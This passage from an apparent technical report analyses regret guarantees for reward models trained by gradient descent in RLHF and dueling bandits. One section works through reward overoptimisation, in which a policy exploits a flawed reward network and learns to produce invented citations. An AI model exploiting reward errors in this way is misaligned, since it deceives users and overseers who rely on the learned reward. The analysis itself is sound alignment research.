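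A solver can still get close to the true function, as Assumption 2b requires. Suppose a developer always lists a new model's response first, and it wins 60% of the time on every prompt. A solver that forecasts the share of wins so far has an expected squared error, measured against the true 60%, of $0.24/(t-1)$ in round $t$. Over 10,000 rounds, these errors total about 2.4. The solver's regret against an interpolating network is about 2,402, nearly all of which comes from noise in the labels.

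The running average does well because the true probability happens to be constant. No solver could stay close to every function that an interpolating network can represent. If each prompt's win probability were 1/4 or 3/4, chosen by a coin toss unrelated to the prompt, the best forecast for a new prompt would be 1/2, and its total squared error would be 625 after 10,000 rounds. Realizability is therefore too weak an assumption for these networks. A useful guarantee must also restrict the true preferences, for example by requiring similar prompts to have similar probabilities.

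### The claim of logarithmic regret

The noise floor contradicts the strongest claim about wide networks, which is Deb and colleagues' claim that prediction regret is of order $\log T$. They assume only that the average label for an input $x$ is $h(x)$ for some unknown function $h$, so the labels can be random. Their general bound on prediction regret has the form $C\log T + \varepsilon T + 2H$, where $\varepsilon$ is small for wide networks and $H$ is the total loss of the best fixed weights in hindsight.

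To remove the term $2H$, Deb and colleagues prove that a network of width at least of order $T^4$ can output any chosen values between 0 and 1 on $T$ inputs, using weights inside the ball that training must stay in. These weights can reproduce the labels, so $H$ is at most a constant. They conclude that the solver's own cumulative loss is of order $\log T$.

This conclusion is impossible with random labels, because the solver predicts each label before seeing it. Deb and colleagues use half the squared error, so the floor in the example is about 937 after 10,000 rounds. Another 10,000 rounds would double the floor but add only 0.7 to $\log T$.

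With noisy labels, the theorem can't give logarithmic regret even if the network is too small to interpolate them. The solver's loss is its regret plus $H$, so it is at most $3H + C\log T + \varepsilon T$. Noisy labels make this loss grow in proportion to $T$. If $C$ is a constant and $\varepsilon T$ is small, $H$ must do the same, and so must the bound on the regret.

Wide networks can fit random labels, so interpolation is not the faulty step in the proof. One gap is in the argument that each round's loss has a unique minimiser. The perturbation would penalise movement in every direction if it were averaged over all possible sign patterns, but the algorithm uses only about $8\log m$ patterns, where $m$ is the width. For $T = 10{,}000$ rounds, the proof needs a width of order $T^5$, or $10^{20}$ neurons ignoring constants, which means about 368 patterns for more than $10^{20}$ weights. To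 first order, the weights can then move in a vast number of directions without changing the output or any of the perturbations. The proof bounds the curvature with high probability in any single direction, but not in all directions at once.

The same problem affects the step from predictions to decisions. SquareCB needs low regret against $h$, but the theorem concerns regret against the best fit in hindsight. Deb and colleagues connect the two by arguing that the solver's total loss is only of order $\log T$, so its regret against $h$ must be small. Unless the total loss is that small, their bound of order $\sqrt{KT}$ on decision regret is unproven, although it might still hold.

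Their version for the logarithmic loss excludes labels of exactly 0 or 1, because a network with finite outputs cannot produce those probabilities. A developer could replace these labels with 0.1 and 0.9, but the new labels would still be random. With win probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4, even the best forecasts would have an expected loss of at least 0.28 nats per comparison, or more than 2,800 nats over 10,000 comparisons.

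The version published at ICLR in 2024 keeps the claim of logarithmic regret. Deb and colleagues state that the hindsight loss must be of order $\log T$, and they again consider this condition satisfied because wide networks interpolate. The rewards in their experiments are noiseless, so a cumulative loss of order $\log T$ is possible there.

The older $\sqrt T$ bound on prediction regret avoids the contradiction because its benchmark includes only networks within a fixed distance of the starting weights, and possibly none of these fits $T$ random labels.

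Later work also uses gradient descent as an oracle. *Conservative Contextual Bandits Beyond Linear Representations* (2025) trains a neural network by online gradient descent on noisy costs and states a decision regret of order $\sqrt{KT} + K/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted shortfall against an existing policy. Getting the $\sqrt{KT}$ term from SquareCB's theorem would require the network's forecasts to stay very close to the true costs. A small total loss could not ensure this, because noise in the costs keeps the total loss from being small.

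### Maximum likelihood without a maximum

Greedy sampling, the algorithm of Wu, Yang and colleagues, assumes that the solver returns the exact maximum-likelihood reward function. For one pair of responses with a single label favouring the first, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the first response's score minus the second's. This loss always falls as $d$ grows, so no finite $d$ minimises it.

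Suppose the first response would win 60% of the time. Gradient descent on $d$, starting from zero with a step size of 1, gives a forecast of about 99% after 100 steps and 99.99% after 10,000. Between those points, the training loss falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, but the expected excess log loss on fresh labels for the same pair rises from 1.2 to 3.0 nats, so moving closer to the maximum makes the forecast worse.

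Collecting more pairs does not help if each has only one label. In 1957, Lester Ford gave the condition under which Bradley–Terry scores for a fixed set of items have a maximum-likelihood estimate. For every way of dividing the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, note that RLHF datasets typically have a single comparison per prompt, which violates this condition. A ranking of several responses by one annotator also violates it, because the top response never loses.

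If a neural network ranks every training pair correctly, doubling its output-layer weights doubles every score difference and lowers the loss on every pair. Such a network therefore has no maximum-likelihood weights either, even though it shares weights between prompts and its scores can't all be set independently. The problem disappears only if the network cannot fit some of the labels, for example because the same pair is labeled in both directions.

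Bounding the scores restores a maximum but doesn't make it accurate. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, as Wu and colleagues assume, the best fit to a single label sets the difference to 1 or −1. Its forecast is therefore 73% or 27%, whatever the true probability. For a true probability of 60%, the mean squared error is

$$0.6\,(0.731-0.6)^2 + 0.4\,(0.269-0.6)^2 \approx 0.054 .$$

Always forecasting 50% has an error of 0.01, so the exact maximiser does five times worse than ignoring the data.

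This is consistent with the lemma behind greedy sampling, which bounds the total squared error by $2\log(N/\delta)$ for a class of $N$ functions. To fit every possible set of $n$ labels, a class needs at least $2^n$ functions, which makes the bound at least $1.38\,n$. Each squared error is at most 1, so the total can't exceed $n$ anyway, and the lemma holds but provides no information. The earlier class of $2^{1000}$ functions avoids this problem because it can't fit every labelling of more than 1,000 comparisons.

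### How developers avoid the exact fit

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model for a single epoch, or one pass over the data, because it quickly overfitted with more. Annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which produced 6 to 36 comparisons. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the network trained on the same responses repeatedly and overfitted even within one epoch. They solved this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt in one update.

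Training for one epoch limits the influence of any one label. If a score difference starts at zero and receives a single gradient step, a step size of 0.8 moves it to 0.4, which corresponds to a forecast of 60%. A step size of 4 moves it to 2, which corresponds to 88%. The step size, not the likelihood, therefore determines how confident the network becomes.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, address the decline in reward models after the first epoch by moving every label part of the way towards the network's current prediction at the end of each epoch. A label of 1 might become 0.9, then 0.84, so its effect on the network weakens.

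A simple case shows the effect, in a calculation that is original and not taken from their paper. Let one pair have $n$ labels with average $\bar y$, and let $d$ be a free score difference that starts at zero. With small steps, $d$ changes at the rate $\alpha n(\bar y - \sigma(d))$ and $\bar y$ at the rate $-\beta(\bar y - \sigma(d))$. The quantity $d + (\alpha n/\beta)\,\bar y$ therefore stays constant, and training stops when the average label equals the forecast. If the original average was $\bar y_0$, the final difference satisfies

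$$n\big(\bar y_0 - \sigma(d)\big) = \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\, d .$$

Minimising the logistic loss plus a penalty of $\frac{\beta}{2\alpha}d^2$ leads to the same equation, so in this case smoothing the labels is equivalent to penalising large score differences. With $\alpha = \beta$, one win gives a cautious forecast of 60%. After many labels, the forecast nearly matches the observed share, so 60 wins in 100 comparisons give 59.6%.

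Other methods change the training objective. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) adds a penalty if the scores in a batch do not sum to zero. This discourages extreme scores, but it can't by itself ensure that the objective has a maximum, since scores of 50 and −50 also sum to zero.

The objective of Hong and colleagues does have a finite optimum. Their network reads several example comparisons before judging a new pair, and it outputs a Beta distribution over the win probability, with mean $\mu$ and concentration $\tau$. The objective rewards the network for giving the observed winner a high probability, and penalises it for departing from a prior distribution. If the prior is uniform and the penalty has weight $\lambda$, the best values for a single label are

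$$\mu = \frac{1 + 1/\lambda}{2 + 1/\lambda}, \qquad \tau = 2 + \frac1\lambda .$$

The forecast for the winner is 2/3 with $\lambda = 1$ and 92% with $\lambda = 0.1$. Hong and colleagues divide the weight by the number of example comparisons, so with 16 examples and an initial weight of 1, the optimal forecast is 94%.

This result only rules out certainty, although the paper describes it as a guarantee against over-optimisation. The penalty alone determines the optimum for one label, so the optimum is the same whether the true probability is 60% or 95%. The theorem also treats $\mu$ and $\tau$ as free numbers, whereas gradient descent has to reach them by adjusting shared weights.

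The forecast can reflect the true probability only if the network treats many similar pairs alike. If the first response wins a share $p$ of them, the same calculation gives $\mu = (1+p/\lambda)/(2+1/\lambda)$. Because the penalty applies to every comparison, it still shifts the forecast towards 50% however much data there is. The table compares the methods for a true probability of 60%, assuming that all comparisons are of one pair and that the scores can be adjusted freely.

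| Training objective | Forecast after one win | Forecast after 60 wins in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact maximum likelihood | Approaches 100% | 60% |
| Maximum likelihood, rewards between 0 and 1 | 73% | 60% |
| Label smoothing with $\alpha = \beta$ | 60% | 59.6% |
| Hong and colleagues, $\lambda = 1$ | 67% | 53% |
| Hong and colleagues, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 92% | 58% |

Hong and colleagues also tested whether forecasts follow a known mixture of preferences. They reversed a chosen share of the example comparisons about moral dilemmas, then checked whether the network's choices shifted in proportion. The network's calibration error was lower than that of a language model asked to judge the pairs. Because the experimenters set the mixture, this test is closer than an accuracy figure to what the theorems require.

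### Networks that differ only in their random seed

Even when a best fit exists, more than one network may achieve it. Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of two features, correctness and length, and in every training pair one response is one unit higher on both. The data then determine only the sum of the two weights. Gradient descent changes both weights equally, so their difference keeps its random starting value.

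If one run starts with weights of 0.5 for correctness and −0.5 for length, and another starts with the reverse, both can learn to predict 60% on the training pairs, which is an exact maximum-likelihood fit. But the two networks disagree when a short correct answer is compared with one that is one unit longer and one unit less correct. The first network assigns a 73% probability to the correct answer being preferred, and the second assigns 27%.

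In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) report such disagreements between real reward models. They trained models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. The models performed similarly on held-out data of the same kind but often gave very different rewards to the outputs of language models trained to score highly. Optimising a language model against one reward model did not reliably raise its score from another. Averaging several reward models helped, especially if they came from separate pretraining runs, but some errors remained because all the models shared them. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, also report inconsistencies between independently trained reward models on several public datasets.

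Disagreement between two networks gives a lower bound on their error without any new labels. If their forecasts for a comparison differ by $\Delta$, the average of their squared errors is at least $\Delta^2/4$, whatever the true probability is. In the earlier MinMaxDB example, the assumed regret allowed a typical error of at most 1.6 percentage points in the win probability. If two networks typically differ by more than 3.2 points on the comparisons that arise, at least one of them exceeds this limit. Agreement would not show that either network is within the limit, because both could make the same mistake.

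### A promise that could hold

A meaningful promise would measure how close the forecasts are to the true win probabilities, and it would apply to the training procedure that developers actually run. Let $\hat P_t$ be the network's forecast function in round $t$, $z_t$ the comparison, and $P^\star$ the true preference function. The promise could be that, for every $P^\star$ in a specified set $\mathcal P$,

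$$\Pr\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat P_t(z_t)-P^\star(z_t)\big)^2 \le R(T)\Big] \ge 1-\delta ,$$

where $R(T)$ is a known bound that grows more slowly than $T$. The probability covers the random labels, the starting weights and the order of the data.

This is Assumption 2b with a named procedure and an explicit restriction on the truth. The set $\mathcal P$ has to be much smaller than the set of functions the network can represent, because no solver could stay close to all of those functions. The procedure includes the number of epochs, the step size and any smoothing or penalty. Each of these changes the forecasts, so a bound for one epoch of training would not cover a second.

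Such a promise does not require the solver to minimise the training loss. Yang and Li's theorem on low-degree polynomials gives such a bound for numerical labels. None of the theorems discussed so far gives one for a reward network of ordinary width trained on human comparisons.

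## Whether accuracy on past comparisons carries over to the next ones

Gradient descent fits a reward network to comparisons that already have labels, but decision regret depends on how well the network predicts the comparisons that come next. If all comparisons are drawn independently from one distribution, a network that predicts a large sample well will usually predict new comparisons well too. But in RLHF and dueling bandits, the learner's choices determine what people compare next, and this can include responses unlike any in the data. The case for gradient descent as a good enough solver rests mostly on data that resemble the training data, whereas an online oracle must predict well on whatever comparisons the learner's choices produce.

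### An exact fit to the past can fail

Suppose there is one pair of responses and two candidate functions, "the first always wins" and "the second always wins". In each round, the solver predicts with the candidate that best fits the labels so far. A hostile annotator who knows this always picks the response the solver didn't predict. After 10,000 rounds the solver has been wrong every time, although one of the two candidates was right at least 5,000 times.

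Exponential weights avoids this trap by spreading weight over all the candidates, but it has to keep a score for each of them. In *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, Hazan and Koren (2015) asked whether a perfect fitting oracle could remove the need for these scores. Their oracle instantly returns the best of $N$ functions for any weighted list of past rounds. With independent examples, such an oracle lets a learner succeed in time of order $\log N$. On an arbitrary sequence, they prove that even with the oracle a learner needs time of order $\sqrt N$ to guarantee an average regret below 1/2, and they give an algorithm that achieves this up to logarithmic factors. The two times are 40 and about a million steps for $N = 2^{40}$, and 1,000 and about $3 \times 10^{150}$ steps for the class of $2^{1000}$ networks in the first section.

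The lower bound applies to classes with no structure that a learner could exploit. Linear functions have such structure, and fast online methods exist for them. Neural networks may have it too, but someone would have to find it, because the ability to fit past data is not enough in general for fast online learning.

### Turning offline estimates into online ones

Real annotators are noisy but rarely hostile. Under Assumption 2b, labels come from the true function plus noise, and only the inputs are arbitrary. Foster, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Online Estimation via Offline Estimation*, study whether good offline estimates are enough in this case. Let $\hat f_t$ be the estimate after $t-1$ comparisons and $D$ a measure of error, such as squared error. The offline and online requirements are

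$$\sum_{s<t} D\big(\hat f_t(z_s), f^\star(z_s)\big) \le b \quad\text{for every } t, \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(\hat f_t(z_t), f^\star(z_t)\big) \text{ is small.}$$

The offline requirement tests each estimate on the comparisons it was trained on, and the online requirement tests it on the next one. If every comparison is new, the estimate in each round can be correct on all past comparisons and still be wrong about the next.

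A learner that uses the latest estimate unchanged has a total error of at most order $(b+1)\,|\mathcal X| \log T$, where $|\mathcal X|$ is the number of distinct inputs. This bound is useful only if the same inputs recur often. Foster, Han and colleagues prove that no method that uses only the latest estimate can do much better. For some classes of a million functions, such a method's total error can reach the order of a million, although the logarithm of the class size is only about 14. MinMaxDB and SquareCB use their oracle this way, so an offline guarantee for a reward network doesn't justify using it in either algorithm.

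A learner that remembers all earlier estimates can do far better. It keeps every function that agrees, to within $b$, with each earlier estimate on the comparisons used to produce that estimate, and it predicts with the average of the remaining functions. When this average is badly wrong about a new comparison, many of the remaining functions must be wrong too. Later estimates are accurate on that comparison, so the learner soon discards these functions. The total error is of order $(b+1)\log|\mathcal F|$, so the offline estimates contain enough information to predict new comparisons well. However, the learner has to go through every function in the class.

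Foster, Han and colleagues show that this much computation is unavoidable in general if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. For some classes, an efficient offline estimator makes no mistakes on past data, yet every polynomial-time online method that relies on it has a total error of at least $T/4$. Seeing the original labels would not help, because an estimator that makes no mistakes on past data already reveals them. The proof uses an improper estimator, and it is an open problem whether a proper one would make efficient conversion possible.

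Conditional density estimation, in which the learner predicts the whole distribution of a random outcome, is an exception. Preference prediction is a case of this, because a win probability fully describes the distribution of a two-valued label. The result measures error by squared Hellinger distance, and the squared error in the win probability is at most twice that distance. The result requires that no two functions in the class assign very different probabilities to the same outcome. With rewards between 0 and 1, the ratio of two such probabilities never exceeds $e \approx 2.7$.

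For these problems, Foster, Han and colleagues convert any efficient online algorithm that reads the labels into one that needs only offline estimates. The converted algorithm waits for several later estimates of a past comparison, averages them, draws an artificial label from the average, and passes it to the original algorithm. If the original has a total error of order $\log T$, the converted one has an error of order $\sqrt T$. But the theorem assumes an efficient online algorithm for the class, and developers have no such algorithm for reward networks. The exception therefore shows that hiding the labels does little harm, but it doesn't provide a way to build an online oracle out of gradient descent on past data.

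### Fitting the past with added noise

The hostile annotator succeeds because the solver is predictable. Follow-the-perturbed-leader removes this weakness by adding noise to the fitting problem. Suggala and Netrapalli (2019), in *Online Non-Convex Learning*, analyse it for nonconvex losses. If $\ell_s(\theta)$ is the loss of weights $\theta$ in round $s$, the learner chooses

$$\theta_t \approx \arg\min_\theta \; \sum_{s<t} \ell_s(\theta) - \langle \xi_t, \theta\rangle,$$

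where each coordinate of $\xi_t$ is a random draw from an exponential distribution. When two candidates fit almost equally well, the noise decides between them, so the annotator can't tell which forecast to contradict. The noise also makes the solution stable, because one more comparison seldom changes the minimiser by much. Too much noise leads to poor forecasts, so the learner has to balance the two effects. Suggala and Netrapalli prove that some randomness is essential, since no deterministic method can guarantee vanishing average regret on nonconvex losses.

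Their solver may be imperfect. It has to return weights whose objective is within $\alpha + \beta\|\xi_t\|_1$ of the minimum, where $\|\xi_t\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the noise. For $d$ weights and a suitable amount of noise, the average regret is of order

$$\frac{d^{3/2}}{\sqrt T} + \alpha + \beta\, d^{3/2}\sqrt T .$$

To keep the best rate, $\alpha$ must be of order $1/\sqrt T$ and $\beta$ of order $1/T$. This requirement is severe because $\alpha$ applies to the total loss over all past rounds. If training on a million comparisons ends 0.001 nats per comparison above the minimum, the total excess is 1,000 nats. With $\beta = 0$, the bound then allows an average regret of order 1,000 per round, while a coin-toss forecast has a loss of only 0.69.

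Nobody has shown that stochastic gradient descent meets this requirement for reward networks. Suggala and Netrapalli assume it because such heuristics seem to find approximate global optima quickly in practice. Even with a perfect solver, the term $d^{3/2}/\sqrt T$ drops below 1 only when $T$ exceeds $d^3$, which is a billion comparisons for a network with 1,000 weights.

### Limits on how fast the comparisons can change

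Much better results are possible if the inputs cannot change too abruptly. A sequence of inputs is $\sigma$-smooth if, whatever has happened so far, no kind of input is more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely in the next round as under some fixed base distribution. With $\sigma = 1$, the inputs are independent draws from the base distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a kind of comparison that makes up 1% of the base distribution can make up at most 10% of the next round. So a network's mistakes on rare comparisons can't matter often unless the learner keeps visiting those comparisons, and then the comparisons soon appear in the training data.

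*Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Han and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into an algorithm. With high probability, $T$ smooth inputs look like a selection from roughly $T/\sigma$ independent draws from the base distribution, so the learner can make such draws itself, label them at random, and add them to the real data before fitting. For yes-or-no predictions, the algorithm adds about $T/\sqrt\sigma$ artificial examples and needs one fit per round. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{dT/\sqrt\sigma}$, where $d$ is now the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

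The oracle needs to work only on inputs from the base distribution or the smooth sequence, and small errors are acceptable. Gradient descent is closer to meeting this requirement than to meeting a guarantee for every possible dataset. But the oracle must still fit data with many random labels nearly optimally, and success on natural data is little evidence that gradient descent can do this.

The learner must also be able to sample from the base distribution. Voitovych, Block and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning*, remove this condition. In each round, their algorithm draws a standard normal number $g_s$ for every past example and minimises

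$$\sum_{s<t}\big[\ell(f(z_s), y_s) + g_s f(z_s)\big].$$

For yes-or-no predictions with the loss $-y\,f(z)$, this means replacing each label $y_s$ with $y_s - g_s$, which ordinary training code could do. The regret is of order $d\sqrt{T/\sigma}$, and the learner doesn't need $\sigma$, $T$ or the base distribution as inputs. But the theorem assumes an exact minimiser in every round. Voitovych and colleagues say that stochastic gradient descent routinely solves such problems "at least approximately", but they don't prove that an approximate solution preserves the bound for neural networks.

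If the true function belongs to the class, even plain refitting works. Block, Rakhlin and Shetty (2024), in *On the Performance of Empirical Risk Minimization with Smoothed Data*, bound the total squared error of the exact least-squares fit, recomputed after every round, by order $\sqrt{dT}/\sigma$ up to logarithmic factors. The total error would be of order $\log T$ with independent inputs, but they prove that growth of order $\sqrt T$ is unavoidable for refitting on smooth data. Their bound can be used directly in SquareCB, where it gives the same $T^{3/4}$ rate of decision regret as online gradient descent on linear functions. However, the explicit bound contains the factor $20\log^3 T$, so even for $\sigma = 1$ it is vacuous until $T$ exceeds two billion.

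#### Penalised policies produce smooth comparisons

RLHF with a KL penalty satisfies the smoothness condition, by a short argument that is original to this report and not a published theorem. Greedy sampling draws prompts independently and compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy $\pi_0$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response is more than $e^\eta$ times as likely under the current policy as under $\pi_0$. If the base distribution draws a random prompt and two responses from $\pi_0$, the comparisons are therefore smooth with $\sigma = e^{-\eta}$, however the learned reward changes from round to round.

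The theorem of Block and colleagues therefore applies to an exact least-squares fit of the win probabilities, and it bounds the total squared error on the next comparisons by order $e^\eta\sqrt{dT}$. This is a type 2b guarantee, and unlike the earlier bound for greedy sampling, it doesn't depend on the eluder dimension. A developer can also sample from this base distribution, as the algorithm of Haghtalab and colleagues requires.

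The strength of the penalty matters a great deal because the factor $e^\eta$ grows exponentially with $\eta$. If both responses come from the current policy, the factor becomes $e^{2\eta}$. Practical training methods only approximate the ideal penalised policy, and a limit on the average divergence still allows some individual responses to become far more likely. Block and colleagues note that certain average measures of divergence can replace the strict limit. The solver must still find the exact best fit in a class too small to fit arbitrary labels, and gradient descent on a large network does not provide this.

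### Collecting data where the next decisions will need it

A learner can also avoid the gap by choosing actions so that its data cover the decisions it might make next. Simchi-Levi and Xu's algorithm does this for a small number of actions, and Qin and Zhang generalise it in their OE2D framework.

Suppose the network's mean squared error on the data for some context is $\varepsilon$, and the data include action $a$ with probability $p(a)$. The error on $a$ alone is then at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/p(a)}$. An action with a small $p(a)$ could have a badly wrong estimate without raising the average error. OE2D limits $1/p(a)$, which Qin and Zhang call coverage. With $K$ actions, it chooses probabilities that satisfy

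$$\frac{1}{p(a)} \le K + \gamma \cdot \text{gap}(a),$$

where the gap is the difference between the highest predicted reward and the predicted reward of $a$. With three actions, $\gamma = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, an action that the network rates 0.1 below the best has an error of at most 0.036. For one rated 0.4 below the best, the limit is 0.066. The less promising action gets less data, but its possible error stays far smaller than its gap, so the learner can safely neglect it.

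For language models, $K$, the number of possible responses, is enormous. OE2D can replace it with the number of features if, for each prompt, the reward is a linear function of known features, or such a function passed through a fixed curve. The output layer of a reward network is linear in the features it receives, and Liu and colleagues list 4,096 of them for the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model. Regret would then scale with $\sqrt{4096} = 64$ instead of $\sqrt{K}$. But developers usually train all the layers, so the features change during training. For general networks, measuring coverage requires the same kind of nonconvex search over pairs of networks as computing the bonus in optimistic algorithms.

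OE2D requires less of the solver than the other methods do. Like FALCON+, it needs only an offline regression oracle. Gradient descent could plausibly serve as one, but its error still has no proven bound.

Qin and Zhang also relax the assumption that contexts are independent draws from one distribution. If no context ever becomes more than $A$ times as likely as under a base distribution, the regret bound grows by a factor of $A^{3/2}$, which is 8 when $A = 4$. They believe this is the first result for an offline oracle when contexts are not identically distributed. The result is for numerical rewards, but Saha and Schapire use similar action probabilities for comparisons when the number of actions is small or the rewards are linear.

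### Low training error with high regret

Developers often train a reward network once and then optimise a language model against it. They don't use later comparisons to correct the network, so the result depends on whether it is also accurate on the responses that the optimised model produces. Liu and colleagues warn that a policy may drift from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

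In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error, however small, some realistic data distributions allow a reward function with that error to produce a policy with high regret. They call this an error-regret mismatch, and show that similar problems persist when a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference policy.

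Suppose, for example, that one response in 10,000 from the reference policy contains an invented citation and has a true reward of 0, while all other responses have a true reward of 0.5. The network learns the 0.5 but assigns a reward of 1 to responses with invented citations. Its mean squared error is only 0.0001, and invented citations appear in about one comparison in 5,000, so a test of ordinary size would probably miss the mistake. A policy that maximises the learned reward would produce only responses with invented citations. The table shows the outcome with a KL penalty, where a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty.

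| $\eta$ | Responses with invented citations | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.5% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 15 | 15% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 69% | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 25 | 96% | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The penalty works well up to a point and then fails quickly. Half of the responses contain invented citations when $e^{\eta/2}$ reaches 10,000, which happens at $\eta \approx 18$. Training seems to keep improving if judged by the learned reward alone.

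The rarer the responses that the policy could favour, the lower the mean squared error must be. To keep the error on every response below 0.1 when the rarest has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the mean squared error must be below $0.01/10{,}000$, or one millionth. A particular text of 100 tokens can be so improbable that no feasible error would be low enough. A guarantee must then limit how far the policy moves, as the coverage factor does in Higuchi and colleagues' bound for single-index rewards.

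### What fresh comparisons recover

Asking annotators to compare responses from the new policy corrects some of these errors quickly, because the policy often produces the responses that the network overrates. In the example with $\eta = 20$, 69% of the new policy's responses contain invented citations. Annotators prefer such a response to an ordinary one 38% of the time, whereas the network predicts 62%, and about 50 labels are enough to reveal the difference.

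Errors in the other direction can last much longer. Suppose instead that the rare response has a true reward of 1 and the network gives it 0. With $\eta = 20$, the new policy produces it about once in 220 million responses, so comparing the policy's own responses will almost never reveal the mistake. Greedy sampling always takes one response from the reference policy, so the rare response still appears in about one in 10,000 comparisons.

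In experiments, too, retraining helps but doesn't solve the problem. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulates repeated rounds of reward learning and policy training, with a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human annotators. Overoptimisation, in which a policy exploits errors in the learned reward, decreased over successive rounds as the reward models came closer to the gold standard. The improvement began to level off after three rounds, and no method eliminated overoptimisation. Restarting each round from the base policy was the most robust choice, although it limited how far the policy could be optimised. This fits the analysis of smooth data, since restarting probably keeps the policy closer to responses that the comparisons already cover, but the simulation doesn't isolate this cause.

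A reward network that worked well for one policy may also fail for another. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues reused learned rewards to train new policies from random starting weights, in small tabular problems and continuous control tasks. They report failures, although earlier work had found that agents trained alongside the reward function performed well. A new policy can pass through situations that the original one had already learned to avoid by the time people labelled its behaviour.

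How developers retrain the network also matters. Most of the theorems about refitting assume a new best fit to all the data, but continuing from the old weights takes less computation. Bornschein and colleagues found that training in sequence on ImageNet led to a higher test loss until extra computation and tuning removed the disadvantage. The effect on reward networks could be larger or smaller, because each round of RLHF changes the distribution of responses as well as adding data.

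Developers can measure how much accuracy drops after each policy update by recording the network's squared loss on the first new comparisons, before training on them, and comparing it with the loss on held-out comparisons from the previous round. Each set needs its own estimate of the noise floor, because people may disagree more often about the new responses than about the old ones.

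## How much an imperfect solver costs the guarantee

Qin and Zhang call a reduction error-limiting if its regret is small whenever the regression error is small. MinMaxDB and FALCON+ both have this property, but a small prediction error can still allow a large decision regret. To see how large, suppose the solver's error never falls below some level, however many comparisons it is trained on. Calculations in this section without a named source are original, not published theorems.

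### Online regression

Suppose that a network's forecasts have an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ per round, on the duels that MinMaxDB draws and on its scale from −1 to 1. The total error over $T$ rounds is then $\varepsilon T$. Substituting this for $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)$ in the theorem of Saha and Krishnamurthy gives

$$\text{decision regret} \;\le\; \sqrt{5KT\cdot\varepsilon T} \;=\; T\sqrt{5K\varepsilon}.$$

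If the solver also has an ordinary regret $R$ that grows more slowly than $T$, the bound is at most $\sqrt{5KTR} + T\sqrt{5K\varepsilon}$. Averaged over rounds, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second stays constant.

With 10 actions, the lasting term is 0.32 per round when the squared error $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and 0.032 when it is 0.0001. Cutting the squared error by a factor of 100 therefore reduces this term only by a factor of 10. These figures leave out the factor $\sqrt5$, which the table includes.

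| Squared error $\varepsilon$ | Typical error in win probability | Bound on regret per round | Best long-run $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 7.1 points | 1.00 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 points | 0.71 | 141 |
| 0.001 | 1.6 points | 0.22 | 447 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 points | 0.07 | 1,414 |

Regret cannot exceed 1 per round, so the bound is vacuous once $\varepsilon$ reaches $1/(5K)$, here 0.02. The theorem's condition, $T \ge 4K\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)$, fails at a slightly larger $\varepsilon$, $1/(4K) = 0.025$.

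The last column of the table shows the value of $\gamma$ that minimises the bound in a long run, $\sqrt{20K/\varepsilon}$. A developer who believes the solver is perfect would choose a larger value and explore less. For example, with an assumed prediction regret of 100 over a million rounds, the theorem's formula gives $\gamma = 1{,}414$. If the true lasting error is 0.01, the bound at this setting is 3.6 per round, compared with 0.71 at the setting that minimises it. The mismatch grows with the length of the run, because the formula's $\gamma$ keeps rising while the error stays the same.

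A solver can also be imperfect because it improves slowly. Over a million rounds with 10 actions, and again without the factor $\sqrt5$, a prediction regret of $\log T$ gives a decision regret of about 12,000. A prediction regret of $\sqrt T$ gives 100,000, the same as a lasting error of 0.001. After 100 million rounds, the slow solver's average decision regret per round falls from 0.1 to 0.032, while that of the solver with lasting error stays at 0.1. Foster and Rakhlin show that for neural networks with suitably bounded weights, a decision regret of order $T^{3/4}$ is optimal, up to logarithmic factors. A prediction regret of $\sqrt T$ already gives this rate, so even a perfect solver could not guarantee the faster rate that comes from a prediction regret of $\log T$ for such networks.

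### An approximate maximum-likelihood fit

Greedy sampling relies on an exact maximum-likelihood fit, but its proof uses exactness in a single line. Let $S$ be the total shortfall of the fitted function $\hat P$, meaning the log-likelihood of the true function $P^\star$ minus that of $\hat P$. The inequality from the earlier proof holds for every function in the class, so it also holds for an imperfect fit:

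$$\tfrac12 \sum_{i=1}^n \big(\hat P(z_i)-P^\star(z_i)\big)^2 \;\le\; \log\frac N\delta + \frac S2 .$$

For an exact fit, $S \le 0$, so Wu and colleagues drop the last term. The same step appears in *Beyond RLHF* (2025) and *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026). Keeping the term bounds the total squared error by $2\log(N/\delta) + S$. *A Fast Convergence Theory for Offline Decision Making* (2024) states a lemma of this form for the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how much two distributions differ.

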